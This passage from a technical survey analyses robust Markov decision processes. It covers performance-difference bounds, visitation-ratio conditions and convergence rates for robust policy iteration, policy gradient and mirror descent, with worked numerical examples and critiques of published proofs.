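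$$\Delta(s)=\gamma\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\Big[\sum_{s'}P'(s'\mid s,a)V_U^\pi(s')-\min_{P\in U}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_U^\pi(s')\Big],$$

and adding $\Delta$ to $\bar A_U$ makes the lemma an equality again. For the switch from "wait" to "fix", $p=0.11$ is the worst case for both policies, so $\Delta$ is zero. "Fix" has a robust advantage of 0.693 in R, and the gain is exactly $10\times0.0901\times0.693=0.625$.

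The right-hand side misses the whole gain in a three-state example by Li and colleagues, restated here in rewards with numbers filled in. The agent leaves a hub H for A or B, and nature decides which. B gives a reward of 0.5. A gives 0 for the old policy's action and 1 for the new policy's. Both states lead back to H, which gives no reward. Nature always picks A against the old policy, so the robust value from H is zero. It always picks B against the new policy, so the value is $0.45/0.19=2.37$ at $\gamma=0.9$. The policies differ only in A, but the new policy never reaches A under its worst-case kernel, so the weighted advantages add up to zero. The entire gain comes from $\Delta(\mathrm{H})=0.45$.

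### Checking the published equality

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, a paper from April 2026, states the robust lemma as an equality, with robust improvement exactly equal to the expected robust advantage. The hub example meets the paper's assumptions, which use KL balls around a nominal kernel. Suppose the nominal kernel sends the agent from H to A or B with equal probability. A KL ball of radius $\log 2$, about 0.693, then contains every distribution over A and B. All other moves are deterministic, so their balls contain only the nominal row. For this example, the equality predicts a gain of zero, but the true gain is 2.37.

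The error is in the last step of the proof. At each step of the new policy's trajectory, the proof adds the reward to the discounted old value of the next state and subtracts the old value of the current state. This quantity averages to the robust advantage if the next state comes from the old policy's worst-case kernel, but in this trajectory it comes from the new policy's worst-case kernel.

Changing the equals sign to "at least" corrects the lemma. A positive average robust advantage still guarantees an improvement, so an algorithm that maximises this average maximises a valid lower bound. However, the new policy may still be better when the average is zero.

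An upper bound needs the old policy's worst-case kernel. Let $P$ be such a kernel, with a minimising row for every state and action. The new policy's robust value is at most its value under $P$, and the one-kernel lemma applied to $P$ gives

$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V_U^{\pi}\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi')(s)\,\bar A_U(s).$$

Ma and colleagues state both bounds together and credit them to a 2024 paper by Zhou and coauthors. In the hub example, the system spends 0.474 of its time in A under the new policy and the old worst-case kernel, so the upper bound is 4.74, and the true gain is halfway between the bounds. The bounds are equal when the same kernel is worst for both policies, as in the machine example.

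### Three ways to get the advantages wrong

The condition on every row matters because a worst-case kernel can have arbitrary rows for actions that the policy never takes. Suppose the repair probability under "wait" can range from 0.3 to 0.5. A policy that always fixes never uses that row, so a kernel with 0.5 there is still a worst-case kernel for it. Under this kernel, the advantage of "wait" is $-0.409$, and the lemma would bound the loss from switching to "wait" at 0.864, but the actual loss is 1.210. With the minimising row, the advantage is $-0.573$ and the lemma gives the correct loss. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing the worst-case kernel row by row.

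With an s-rectangular set, even a careful choice of kernel may not help, because the worst block of rows depends on how the agent mixes its actions. In the earlier coin-tossing example, one action reaches the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Every $p$ is a worst case for the fair-coin policy, including $p=1$, under which the first action has an advantage of 0.45. But always taking the first action lowers the robust value from 2.37 to zero. The proof still works for s-rectangular sets if $\bar A_U$ is replaced by $T^{\pi'}V_U^\pi-V_U^\pi$, where $T^{\pi'}$ is the robust Bellman operator for the new policy. For the policy that always takes the first action, this difference is $-0.45$ in the start state.

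Advantages computed from nominal values do not guarantee robust improvement. Li and colleagues describe an agent that can take a reward of 1 immediately or set out on a chain of $k$ states, where the reward at the end is worth 1.01 after discounting. Under a slightly different kernel, the agent falls off the chain with probability 0.01 at each of $k-1$ moves. For $k=100$, the chain is then worth $1.01\times0.99^{99}=0.37$. Setting out has a nominal advantage of 0.01 in the start state, but its robust advantage is at most $-0.63$ if the uncertainty set contains that kernel. No bound on the visitation ratio can correct this, because the agent chooses in the start state, which it visits equally often under both kernels.

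### Improvement without a ratio

If $\bar A_U(s)\ge0$ in every state, the right-hand side of the robust lemma is nonnegative for any distribution of visits, so the robust value doesn't fall from any starting state. If the average advantage is positive in a state $s$, the robust value from $s$ rises by at least that advantage, because an agent that starts in $s$ spends at least a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its discounted time there.

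The old policy's own actions have an average robust advantage of zero, so every state has at least one action whose advantage isn't negative. A new policy can always choose such an action in every state, without any data on visits.

The switch from "wait" to "fix" is of this kind. It changes nothing in W and gains 0.693 in R, so it must help. The size of the improvement still depends on how often the machine visits R. The improvement is larger in the worst case than under the nominal kernel because the machine needs repair ten times as often, even though each repair is worth slightly less (0.693 instead of 0.805).

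A lower bound on the ratio turns a nominal estimate of the gain into a guarantee. If worst-case visits are at least $c$ times nominal visits wherever the new policy gains, its robust value rises by at least $c$ times the gain computed with nominal visits. In the machine example, weighting the robust advantage by nominal visits gives 0.062, and the ratio of 10.1 in R raises this to 0.625. In the hub example, $c$ is zero because the process never visits A under the new worst-case kernel.

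If the initial distribution $\rho$ gives every state positive probability, the ratio of worst-case to nominal visits has a positive lower bound as well as the upper bound derived earlier. The discounted visit frequency of $s$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ under the worst-case kernel and at most $D\rho(s)$ under the nominal kernel, so the ratio is at least $(1-\gamma)/D$.

### When the advantage is positive only on average

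Suppose the working machine can also run slightly faster, for a reward of 1.01 instead of 1 and with the same range of breakdown probabilities. The old policy runs the machine at normal speed and fixes it when it breaks, while the new policy runs it fast and waits when it breaks. Under the nominal kernel, the new policy's value is $1.01\times9.839=9.937$, which is 0.027 more than the old policy's. In the worst case, its value is $1.01\times8.475=8.559$, a loss of 0.540.

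The old policy's robust advantages explain the loss. Running fast has an advantage of 0.01 in W, and waiting has one of $-0.409$ in R. The new policy spends 0.847 of its time in W and 0.153 in R under its worst-case kernel, and $10\times(0.847\times0.01-0.1525\times0.409)$ is $-0.540$. Averaging the same advantages over other visits changes even the sign:

| Visits used as weights | Share of time in R | Average robust advantage | Implied change in value |
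|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, nominal kernel | 0.0089 | 0.0063 | +0.063 |
| New policy, nominal kernel | 0.0161 | 0.0032 | +0.032 |
| New policy, worst-case kernel | 0.1525 | −0.0540 | −0.540 |

An algorithm that had correctly computed every robust advantage, but averaged them over a nominal log, would have accepted this change.

To get a guarantee from nominal visits, one has to separate gains from losses. Let $G$ be the average of the positive parts of $\bar A_U$ under $d(P_0,\pi')$, and $L$ the average size of the negative parts. If the ratio of worst-case to nominal visits lies between $c$ and $C$ in every state, then

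$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V_U^\pi\;\ge\;\frac{cG-CL}{1-\gamma}.$$

The upper bound $C$ limits how much the losses can grow, and the lower bound $c$ limits how much the gains can shrink. The formula guarantees an improvement if $G/L$ exceeds $C/c$. For the new policy, $G=0.0098$ and $L=0.0066$, so the gains are about 1.5 times the losses. The visitation ratio is 0.861 in W and 9.47 in R, so the gains would have to be 11 times the losses. Under the nominal kernel, a bonus of 0.0073 for running fast is enough to justify waiting, but the worst case requires a bonus of 0.074.

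Even with both bounds on the ratio, the average $G-L$ is not enough to guarantee that the robust value rises. If an average of 0.0032 comes from small gains in every state, the robust value must rise. But the same average may come from larger gains that slightly outweigh losses in a rare state, and then the robust value may fall.

It is easy to make the mistake of multiplying an average advantage by a ratio bound without regard to sign. Ma and colleagues report a similar mistake in an earlier version of their convergence proof, which bounded the advantage incorrectly where it was negative. Readers pointed out the error in the public review. The correction added the remainder mentioned earlier, which does not shrink with more iterations.

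Smaller steps help when there is only one kernel. If the agent takes the new actions only with a small probability $\alpha$, its visits stay close to the old policy's. The ratio between the two policies' visits is then harmless, and the average over the old visits gives the right sign when $\alpha$ is small enough. Trust-region methods build on this. In the robust problem, small steps leave the ratio between the kernels unchanged, because the worst-case kernel doesn't approach the nominal one as $\alpha$ goes to zero. For the machine, averaging over the old policy's visits under the nominal kernel predicts a gain of about $0.063\alpha$, while averaging over its visits under the worst-case kernel gives the correct change, a loss of about $0.278\alpha$.

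### How fast greedy improvement converges

A greedy step picks an action with the highest robust advantage in every state. For the old policy above, a greedy step would run the machine fast but keep fixing it. The highest advantage in a state, $M(s)=\max_a A_U^\pi(s,a)$, is never negative, so greedy steps never lower the robust value. If the mismatch coefficient $D$ is finite, they also close a fixed fraction of the gap to the optimum.

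Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal robust policy. To bound the gap, take a worst-case kernel $P$ for the old policy $\pi$ that minimises every row, so that advantages under $P$ are the robust advantages. By the upper bound on robust improvement,

$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi^*}-\rho^\top V_U^\pi\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi^*)(s)\,M(s)\;\le\;\frac{D}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\rho(s)M(s).$$

The gain of the greedy policy $\pi'$ follows from the lower bound, together with the fact that visits are at least $(1-\gamma)\rho(s)$ under any kernel:

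$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V_U^\pi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P',\pi')(s)\,M(s)\;\ge\;\sum_s\rho(s)M(s).$$

The same sum appears at the end of both lines, so the step gains at least $(1-\gamma)/D$ times the gap. The gap that remains is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{D}\Big)\big(\rho^\top V_U^{\pi^*}-\rho^\top V_U^\pi\big).$$

The proof uses two kernels because the robust lemma holds in only one direction. In ordinary MDPs, a standard convergence proof can use the same equality to measure both the gain of a step and the distance to the optimum. Li and colleagues point out that this is not possible in robust MDPs. In the hub example, the weighted advantages under the optimal policy's worst-case kernel are zero even though the old policy is strictly suboptimal.

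If the machine starts in W or R with equal probability, $D$ is 1.9 and the factor is 0.947. If it always starts in W, $D$ is infinite and the bound does not guarantee any progress, although one greedy step takes the agent from "wait" to the optimal "fix". A closer comparison of visits does guarantee progress here. If $d(P,\pi^*)(s)$ is at most $K$ times $d(P',\pi')(s)$ wherever $M(s)$ is positive, the step closes at least $1/K$ of the gap. For this switch the two values are equal, so $K$ is 1 and the step closes the whole gap. $K$ never exceeds $D/(1-\gamma)$, but calculating it in advance requires knowing the optimal policy.

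### Robust policy iteration does not need D

*Robust policy iteration* repeats the greedy step with exact robust values. It has a faster guarantee that uses the monotonicity of the robust Bellman operators and doesn't involve state visits. Monotonicity means that raising the value of any next state cannot lower the operator's output. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization* proves that these operators are monotone and that they are contractions.

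Let $v=V_U^\pi$. The greedy policy satisfies $T^{\pi'}v=Tv\ge v$. Applying $T^{\pi'}$ again and again gives a rising sequence that converges to $V_U^{\pi'}$, so $V_U^{\pi'}\ge Tv$. The optimal robust value $v^*$ solves $v^*=Tv^*$. In every state, therefore,

$$v^*-V_U^{\pi'}\;\le\;Tv^*-Tv\;\le\;\gamma\max_s\,(v^*-v)(s).$$

The largest gap over states shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per step, whatever the starting distribution.

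Since $D$ is at least 1, the factor $1-(1-\gamma)/D$ is never below $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a uniform start in 1,000 states, $D$ can be as large as 1,000. At that value, the bound with $D$ guarantees that the average gap halves only after about 69,000 steps, whereas the bound for policy iteration guarantees that the largest gap halves after 69. Both bounds describe the same algorithm, so the difference is a weakness of the analysis based on state visits.

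Policy iteration avoids $D$ because it improves the action in every state at each step, including states that the current policy never visits. This requires an accurate robust value for every state and action. In a large problem, a learner typically fits these values to samples, and its errors are small only on average over the states in the data.

### Errors that are small on average

Suppose the new policy is only approximately greedy. In state $s$ its average robust advantage falls short of the maximum $M(s)$ by $e(s)\ge0$. The robust lemma then gives

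$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\rho^\top V_U^\pi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P',\pi')(s)\,\big[M(s)-e(s)\big].$$

If training has reduced the average of $e$ under the new policy's nominal visits to $\varepsilon$, its average under the worst-case visits is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the visitation ratio. No separate treatment of gains and losses is necessary here, because $e$ is never negative. The remaining gap after the step is therefore at most

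$$\Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{D}\Big)\times(\text{old gap})+\frac{C\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Repeating the step brings the gap down to at most $CD\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in the limit. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ in *every* state, the argument for policy iteration gives $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead. The first bound has the extra factor $CD$ because its analysis uses only a bound on the average error. For the machine with equal starts in W and R, the two bounds are about $440\varepsilon$ and $100\varepsilon$. If either ratio is infinite, the first bound gives no guarantee, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

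Suppose the optimal policy is to fix the machine in R, but a learner misranks the actions there and waits. The error is 0.409 in R and zero in W. If the machine starts in W and follows the nominal kernel, the average error over the states it visits is only 0.0066, which would correspond to a loss of 0.066 in value. Under the worst-case kernel, the machine visits R 9.47 times as often, which amplifies the loss to 0.625. If the learner instead measures its error on a log from a machine that someone always fixed, the average is only 0.0037, and the amplification is the factor of 17 that combines the change of kernel with a change of policy.

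Errors can also come from the search for the worst-case kernel. If an algorithm stops the search early, it overestimates the policy's robust value, and the policy may appear to improve only because the search didn't find a bad enough kernel. Wang and colleagues warn that such errors can prevent the policy updates from converging, and note that earlier work observed similar behaviour in robust policy iteration.

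### Gradients weighted by visits

A gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions in the direction that raises the value fastest. At a policy with a single worst-case kernel $P$, the derivative of the robust value with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(P,\pi)(s)\,Q_U^\pi(s,a).$$

The derivative for each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, so the gradient is small in a rarely visited state even if the agent behaves badly there. If an agent in a maze stands still, all derivatives outside the first square are zero. If the only reward is several squares away, the derivative in the first square is also zero, because moving one square and then standing still gains nothing. The whole gradient is then zero, although the policy may be far from optimal. Greedy steps with exact values escape this situation by working backwards from the reward, one square at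 a time.

If $D$ is finite, a policy that no small change can improve much must be close to optimal. Researchers call this property *gradient dominance*. The largest first-order improvement available to a policy $\pi$ is $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d(P,\pi)(s)M(s)$. The optimal policy's visits to each state under $P$ are at most $D/(1-\gamma)$ times those of $\pi$, so the gap between $\pi$ and the optimum is at most $D/(1-\gamma)$ times this improvement.

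The robust value is not differentiable everywhere. In the hub example, if the agent takes the better action in A with probability $\alpha$, nature sends it to A when $\alpha$ is below one half and to B otherwise. The robust value from H therefore rises as $4.74\alpha$ up to $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and is flat after that. Li and colleagues prove that for compact (s,a)-rectangular sets, the policies at which such kinks occur have measure zero. Wang and colleagues handle the kinks by proving gradient dominance for a smoothed objective, with a constant that includes $D/(1-\gamma)$ times the square root of the number of state-action pairs. For rectangular, convex sets, they also prove gradient dominance for the search over kernels with the policy held fixed. The constant there is again $D/(1-\gamma)$, because a gradient step on the kernel also barely changes rows in states that the agent seldom visits.

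All of these bounds need a finite $D$. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) ensures this with the usual assumption that the algorithm starts its runs from a distribution $\mu$ that gives every state positive probability. The gap under the real starting distribution $\rho$ is then at most $\max_s\rho(s)/\mu(s)$ times the gap under $\mu$. This factor is 2 for a machine that always starts in W but whose training runs start in W and R equally often.

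## Robust policy gradient and mirror descent with convergence proofs

Gradient dominance is useful only if an algorithm can reach a policy that no small change can improve much, and plain gradient ascent on the robust value may never reach one. Robust value iteration and policy iteration avoid this problem and have better guarantees. But each of their updates solves an optimisation problem for every state, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states, so researchers have looked for gradient methods with convergence proofs.

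### Kinks and the Moreau envelope

Gradient methods are harder to analyse for the robust value because it is neither concave, which would rule out suboptimal local maxima, nor smooth, which would make its slope change gradually.

Even with a single transition kernel, the value can be neither concave nor convex in the policy. Suppose a reward is two moves away. The agent moves with probability $x$ in the first square and $y$ in the second, and the run ends if it doesn't move. The value is then proportional to $xy$, which curves upwards when both probabilities rise together and downwards when one rises as the other falls.

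The robust value is not smooth where the worst-case kernel switches. In the earlier coin-tossing example, one action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. If the agent takes the first action with probability $x$, its robust value at $\gamma=0.9$ is $4.74\min(x,1-x)$. This function peaks at $x=\tfrac12$, and its slope is $4.74$ to the left of the peak and $-4.74$ to the right, however close $x$ is to the peak. Gradient ascent with a fixed step size therefore jumps back and forth across the peak, and the gradient doesn't shrink near the optimum, so its size can't be used to detect a nearly optimal policy.

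Wang and colleagues get around this with the *Moreau envelope*, a smoothed copy of the objective. For rewards it is

$$E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\Big\{\rho^\top V_U^{\pi'}-\ell\,\|\pi-\pi'\|^2\Big\},\qquad \ell=\frac{2\gamma A}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The envelope at $\pi$ is the maximum, over policies $\pi'$, of the robust value of $\pi'$ minus a penalty for its distance from $\pi$. The constant $\ell$ bounds the curvature of the value under any single kernel, and it makes the penalty steep enough for the maximizing $\pi'$ to be unique. With two actions and $\gamma=0.9$, $\ell$ is 3,600. On the tent, the envelope replaces the sharp point with a rounded cap that extends about 0.0003 to either side of $x=\tfrac12$. The slope on the cap is proportional to the distance from the peak, so a small slope means that the policy is nearly optimal.

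The version of gradient dominance that Wang and colleagues state for the envelope is

$$\rho^\top V_U^{\pi^*}-\rho^\top V_U^{\pi}\;\le\;K\,\|\nabla E(\pi)\|,\qquad K=\frac{D\sqrt{SA}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{L}{2\ell},$$

where $L=\sqrt A/(1-\gamma)^2$ bounds how fast the value can change with the policy. The first term of $K$ dominates. For the machine with equal starts in W and R, it is 38 and the second term is 0.02.

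### The double-loop algorithm

*Double-loop robust policy gradient* (DRPG) alternates between a search for a bad kernel and a small change in the policy. Step $t$ goes as follows:

1. The inner loop looks for a kernel $P_t$ in $U$ under which the value of $\pi_t$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_t$ of its robust value.
2. The outer loop computes the ordinary policy gradient under $P_t$ and moves the policy a distance proportional to it.
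3. The result may no longer consist of probabilities, so the algorithm replaces it, state by state, with the nearest probability distribution.
4. The tolerance falls by at least the factor $\gamma$ before the next step.

The decreasing tolerances save computation early on, when an approximate worst-case kernel is enough to find a direction for improving the policy. Single-loop methods save more by alternating one gradient step on the policy with one on the kernel, but Wang and colleagues warn that these methods tend to oscillate.

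To see where the rate comes from, let $g_t$ be the gradient of the envelope at $\pi_t$ and $\eta$ the step size. Adding up the progress over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|g_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{4\ell S}{\eta}+2T\eta\,\ell L^2+4\ell\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\varepsilon_t.$$

The first term on the right is large if the steps are too short to get anywhere. The second accounts for overshooting, and the third for errors in the inner search. With $\eta=\delta/\sqrt T$ for some constant $\delta$, the first two are of order $\sqrt T$. The tolerances add up to at most $\varepsilon_0/(1-\gamma)$, so the third is no larger if $\varepsilon_0\le\sqrt T$. The average of $\|g_t\|^2$ is then of order $1/\sqrt T$, and the smallest $\|g_t\|$ is of order $T^{-1/4}$. Gradient dominance multiplies this by $K$. To bring the gap down to $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to take

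$$T\;\ge\;\frac{K^4}{\varepsilon^4}\Big(\frac{4\ell S}{\delta}+2\delta\ell L^2+\frac{4\ell}{1-\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

Both fourth powers come from the fourth root. Halving the permitted gap multiplies the number of steps by 16, and so does doubling $D$ (apart from the small second term in $K$). With the best choice of $\delta$, the bound grows like $D^4S^3A^5/\big((1-\gamma)^{14}\varepsilon^4\big)$. For the machine with equal starts and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $4\times10^{23}$ steps, although the problem has only one choice, between "fix" and "wait". Wang and colleagues call the guarantee conservative, and it is not a forecast of running time.

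The argument shows that at least one policy in the run is good, but DRPG may return a different one. It returns the policy with the best value found by the inner searches, and early searches may be very loose. For the machine with equal starts, waiting is worth 8.94 under the nominal kernel, and fixing is worth 8.64 in the worst case. If the first tolerance is 1.25, the inner search for "wait" may stop at the nominal kernel. DRPG would then return "wait", whose robust value is only 7.70. Evaluating all candidates again to the same tight precision before choosing would prevent this.

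### Searching for the bad kernel

The count of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ covers outer steps only. For rectangular sets, the inner loop can apply the robust Bellman operator repeatedly with the policy held fixed. Wang and colleagues also propose a gradient search over kernels, using the derivative

$$\frac{\partial\,\rho^\top V^\pi_P}{\partial P(s'\mid s,a)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(P,\pi)(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V^\pi_P(s')\big].$$

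Gradient descent shifts probability towards next states with low values. For convex rectangular sets, it reaches precision $\varepsilon_t$ within $32\gamma S^3AD^2/\big((1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon_t^2\big)$ steps. For the machine and a precision of 0.01, this bound is about $1.7\times10^{13}$ steps, while the Bellman operator needs about 65 rounds.

Falling tolerances make this worse, because the bound for the gradient search grows with $1/\varepsilon_t^2$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a hundred outer steps multiply the bound by more than a billion. The schedule is stricter than the convergence proof requires. The proof uses only the sum of the tolerances, which may be as large as order $\sqrt T$, so a constant tolerance of order $1/\sqrt T$ gives the same rate.

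The gradient search is more useful when the kernel has too many entries to adjust one by one. Wang and colleagues describe each next state by a short vector of features $\phi(s')$ and restrict the search to kernels of the form

$$P(s'\mid s,a)\;\propto\;P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,\exp\!\big(\theta^\top\phi(s')/\lambda_{s,a}\big).$$

This has the same form as the worst-case kernel over a KL ball, with $\theta^\top\phi$ in place of the negative value function. All states share the same $\theta$, so the set of kernels is generally not rectangular, and the guarantee for the gradient search doesn't apply to it.

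### Tests on random and inventory problems

Wang and colleagues first tested DRPG on Garnet problems, which are randomly generated MDPs with a chosen number of states, actions and possible next states. They used three sizes, with both (s,a)-rectangular and s-rectangular sets, and solved 50 instances per setting. They measured DRPG's error against the optimum computed by robust value iteration. The error fell to zero over the iterations, as did the band from the 5th to the 95th percentile of instances. This is good evidence that DRPG finds the optimum in practice, and in far fewer iterations than the bound requires.

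The second test was an inventory problem, in which a retailer chooses order quantities without knowing exactly how demand changes the stock level. DRPG with the feature-based kernels had a much lower worst-case cost than an ordinary policy gradient method at both step sizes tried. That result is less informative, since only DRPG is designed to minimise worst-case cost. The comparison also doesn't show how much performance the robust policy loses under the nominal kernel.

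### A disputed proof

Wang and colleagues state their convergence theorem for any compact uncertainty set, rectangular or not, provided the inner loop is accurate enough. Li and colleagues object, in their paper on non-rectangular sets, that the proof tacitly assumes each policy has finitely many worst-case kernels, an assumption that is difficult to check in practice. It appears in the proof of gradient dominance but not in the theorem, and it fails in the coin-tossing example, where every $p$ between 0 and 1 is a worst case for the optimal policy.

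The finiteness assumption can be dropped. The proof uses it to write a generalised gradient at a kink as a weighted average of finitely many ordinary gradients, one for each of several worst-case kernels. But Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets gives a finite average without that assumption, since an average of any number of gradients with $SA$ entries equals an average of at most $SA+1$ of them.

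The next step of the proof has a more serious problem, an inequality that points the wrong way. Wang and colleagues work with non-negative costs, so their gradients have no negative entries. They bound the gap to the optimum, which cannot be negative, by the inner product of a positive vector with minus such a gradient, which cannot be positive.

A simple change of sign is not enough. At the peak of the tent, the first action is better under the kernel with $p=1$, and the second is better under the kernel with $p=0$. The gradient for either kernel alone therefore suggests that the policy can improve, although the average of the two gradients correctly shows that it can't. If a proof bounds the possible improvement separately for each kernel and then averages the bounds, the result can't reach zero here.

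If the uncertainty set $U$ is compact, convex and s-rectangular, merging the kernels first repairs the theorem. Let $P_1,\dots,P_N$ be worst-case kernels for $\pi$, and let $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_N$ be the weights of their gradients in the average. In each state $s$, we average the kernels' blocks of rows with weights proportional to $\beta_k\,d(P_k,\pi)(s)$. Each averaged block stays in its set $U_s$ because $U_s$ is convex, and the blocks together form a kernel $\bar P$ in $U$ because $U$ is s-rectangular.

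If every state has positive starting probability, all the worst-case kernels give the policy the same value $v$ in every state. The merged kernel therefore satisfies the same Bellman equation and is also a worst case. The flow equations show that its visitation is the average $\sum_k\beta_k\,d(P_k,\pi)$. Its gradient is then exactly the average gradient, because

$$\sum_k \beta_k\,d(P_k,\pi)(s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma P_k(\cdot\mid s,a)\cdot v\big]=d(\bar P,\pi)(s)\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\bar P(\cdot\mid s,a)\cdot v\big].$$

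Gradient dominance for the single kernel $\bar P$ gives the bound. Any two policies are at most $\sqrt{2S}$ apart, so the first term of $K$ becomes $D\sqrt{2S}/(1-\gamma)$, which is no larger than the published term if there are at least two actions. In the coin-tossing example, the merged kernel has $p=\tfrac12$, which makes both actions equally good.

This repair doesn't extend to non-rectangular sets. The merged kernel may lie outside the set, and two worst-case kernels may give the same average value but different values in individual states.

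### Mirror descent without visitation weights

In *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, Li and colleagues leave out the visitation weights, which slow DRPG down in states that the agent seldom visits. Their *robust policy mirror descent* (RPMD) is for (s,a)-rectangular sets and updates every state by

$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot\mid s)=\arg\max_{q}\Big\{\eta_k\sum_a q(a)\,Q_U^{\pi_k}(s,a)-B\big(q,\pi_k(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

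The maximum is over probability distributions $q$ on the actions, and $B$ is a *Bregman divergence*, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. The update is a projected step if $B$ is the squared distance. If $B$ is the KL divergence, the update multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta_kQ_U^{\pi_k}(s,a))$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

An agent that fixes or waits with equal probability has robust action values in R of 7.98 for "fix" and 7.47 for "wait". One KL step of size 1 raises the probability of fixing to 0.63, and one of size 10 raises it to 0.994, regardless of how often the machine breaks. As the step size grows, the update approaches the greedy step of robust policy iteration.

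No step can lower the robust value. The old policy is one of the candidates for $q$, so the new policy has a non-negative average robust advantage in every state, and the robust performance difference lemma does the rest. To measure progress, Li and colleagues use the constant

$$M=\sup_{P\in U}\max_s\frac{d(P,\pi^*)(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

This is $D$ with the supremum over policies removed, because only the visits of an optimal policy $\pi^*$ matter. If $\mathrm{gap}_k$ is the distance of $\pi_k$ from the optimal robust value, then

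$$\mathrm{gap}_{k+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{M}\Big)\mathrm{gap}_k+\frac{1}{M\eta_k}\big(B_k-B'_{k+1}\big),$$

where $B_k$ and $B'_{k+1}$ are the average divergences of $\pi^*$ from $\pi_k$ and from $\pi_{k+1}$. The first term is the contraction of the greedy step, with $M$ in place of $D$. The second is the price of moving only part of the way.

Both averages use the visits of $\pi^*$ under the worst-case kernel of $\pi_k$. At the next step that kernel changes, so $B'_{k+1}$ and $B_{k+1}$ measure the same divergences with different weights and don't cancel. Li and colleagues deal with this through a ratio between kernels,

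$$M'=\sup_{P,P'\in U}\max_s\frac{d(P,\pi^*)(s)}{d(P',\pi^*)(s)},$$

and require each step size to be at least $M'/\big(1-\tfrac{1-\gamma}{M}\big)$ times the one before. The extra terms then add up to at most a fixed amount that shrinks at the same rate as the gap. The number of steps needed is of order $\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each extra digit of accuracy costs a fixed number of steps.

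For the machine with equal starts, $M$ is 1.9 and $M'$ is 2.7. If the agent begins by choosing to fix or wait with equal probability, and the first KL step has size 1, the bound guarantees a gap below 0.1 after 37 steps. The comparable figure for DRPG was $4\times10^{23}$.

But these 37 steps are nearly greedy, because each step size has to be 2.9 times the last and the tenth is already more than 10,000. $M'$ is usually unknown. With a uniform start, $S/(1-\gamma)$ is a safe substitute, but it makes the step sizes grow even faster (by a factor of 21 per step for the machine). The logarithmic rate therefore has little bearing on cautious updates, and robust policy iteration is guaranteed to converge at least as fast without any mismatch constant.

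A constant step size avoids both the growth and the need to know $M'$. With the squared distance as $B$, Li and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{gap}_k\le\frac{M}{(1-\gamma)k}\,\mathrm{gap}_0+\sqrt{\frac{18S^2}{\eta k(1-\gamma)^3}}.$$

This takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps for a fixed $\eta$, or order $1/\varepsilon$ if $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. A similar result holds for other divergences if the uncertainty set has a suitably curved boundary.

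These results assume exact robust action values. In the sample-based version, the learner estimates them by interacting with the nominal environment, and an error of at most $e$ in every state and action adds at most $4e/(1-\gamma)$ to the gap at each step. Over repeated steps, the bound stops improving at $4Me/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $760e$ for the machine. Li and colleagues obtain a sample complexity of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ with growing step sizes, up to logarithmic factors, and order $1/\varepsilon^3$ with constant step sizes. Although the update doesn't use visitation, the estimates have to be accurate even in states that the nominal environment rarely reaches, because $e$ is the largest error over all states and actions.

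### Mirror descent with an inexact inner loop

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) combine the two approaches in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Their double-loop robust policy mirror descent (DRPMD) keeps DRPG's inner search and falling tolerances but replaces the projected step with a mirror-descent update. It doesn't need exact action values, and it also covers *softmax* policies, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable score.

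They announce a rate of order $1/\varepsilon$ for general uncertainty sets, including non-rectangular ones if an oracle solves the inner problem, and a logarithmic rate for special s-rectangular problems in which the action probabilities are adjusted directly. Ignoring constants, going from $\varepsilon^{-4}$ to $\varepsilon^{-1}$ at $\varepsilon=0.01$ reduces the outer steps from 100 million to 100. For s-rectangular sets they also replace the gradient search over kernels with *transition mirror ascent*, whose error shrinks by a constant factor per step, as it does with the Bellman operator.

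The outer rates rely on growing step sizes, which cannot work for every s-rectangular set. In the coin-tossing example, when $x$ is below one half, the worst case is $p=1$ and the update moves towards the first action. Above one half, the worst case is $p=0$ and the update moves back. Shrinking steps settle at the peak, but growing steps overshoot it by more each time, until the agent almost always takes the same action and its robust value is close to zero. Rates that depend on growing steps must therefore come with a condition that excludes this example. RPMD avoids the problem because in an (s,a)-rectangular set the worst row for one action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes the other.

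Wang and colleagues report that a method by Kumar and coauthors also achieves order $1/\varepsilon$ for s-rectangular sets, but only by assuming that the robust value is smooth. They describe a 2024 method by Lin and coauthors as the first single-loop method with a global guarantee for such sets, and say that it avoids a separate inner search.

### Algorithms for non-rectangular sets

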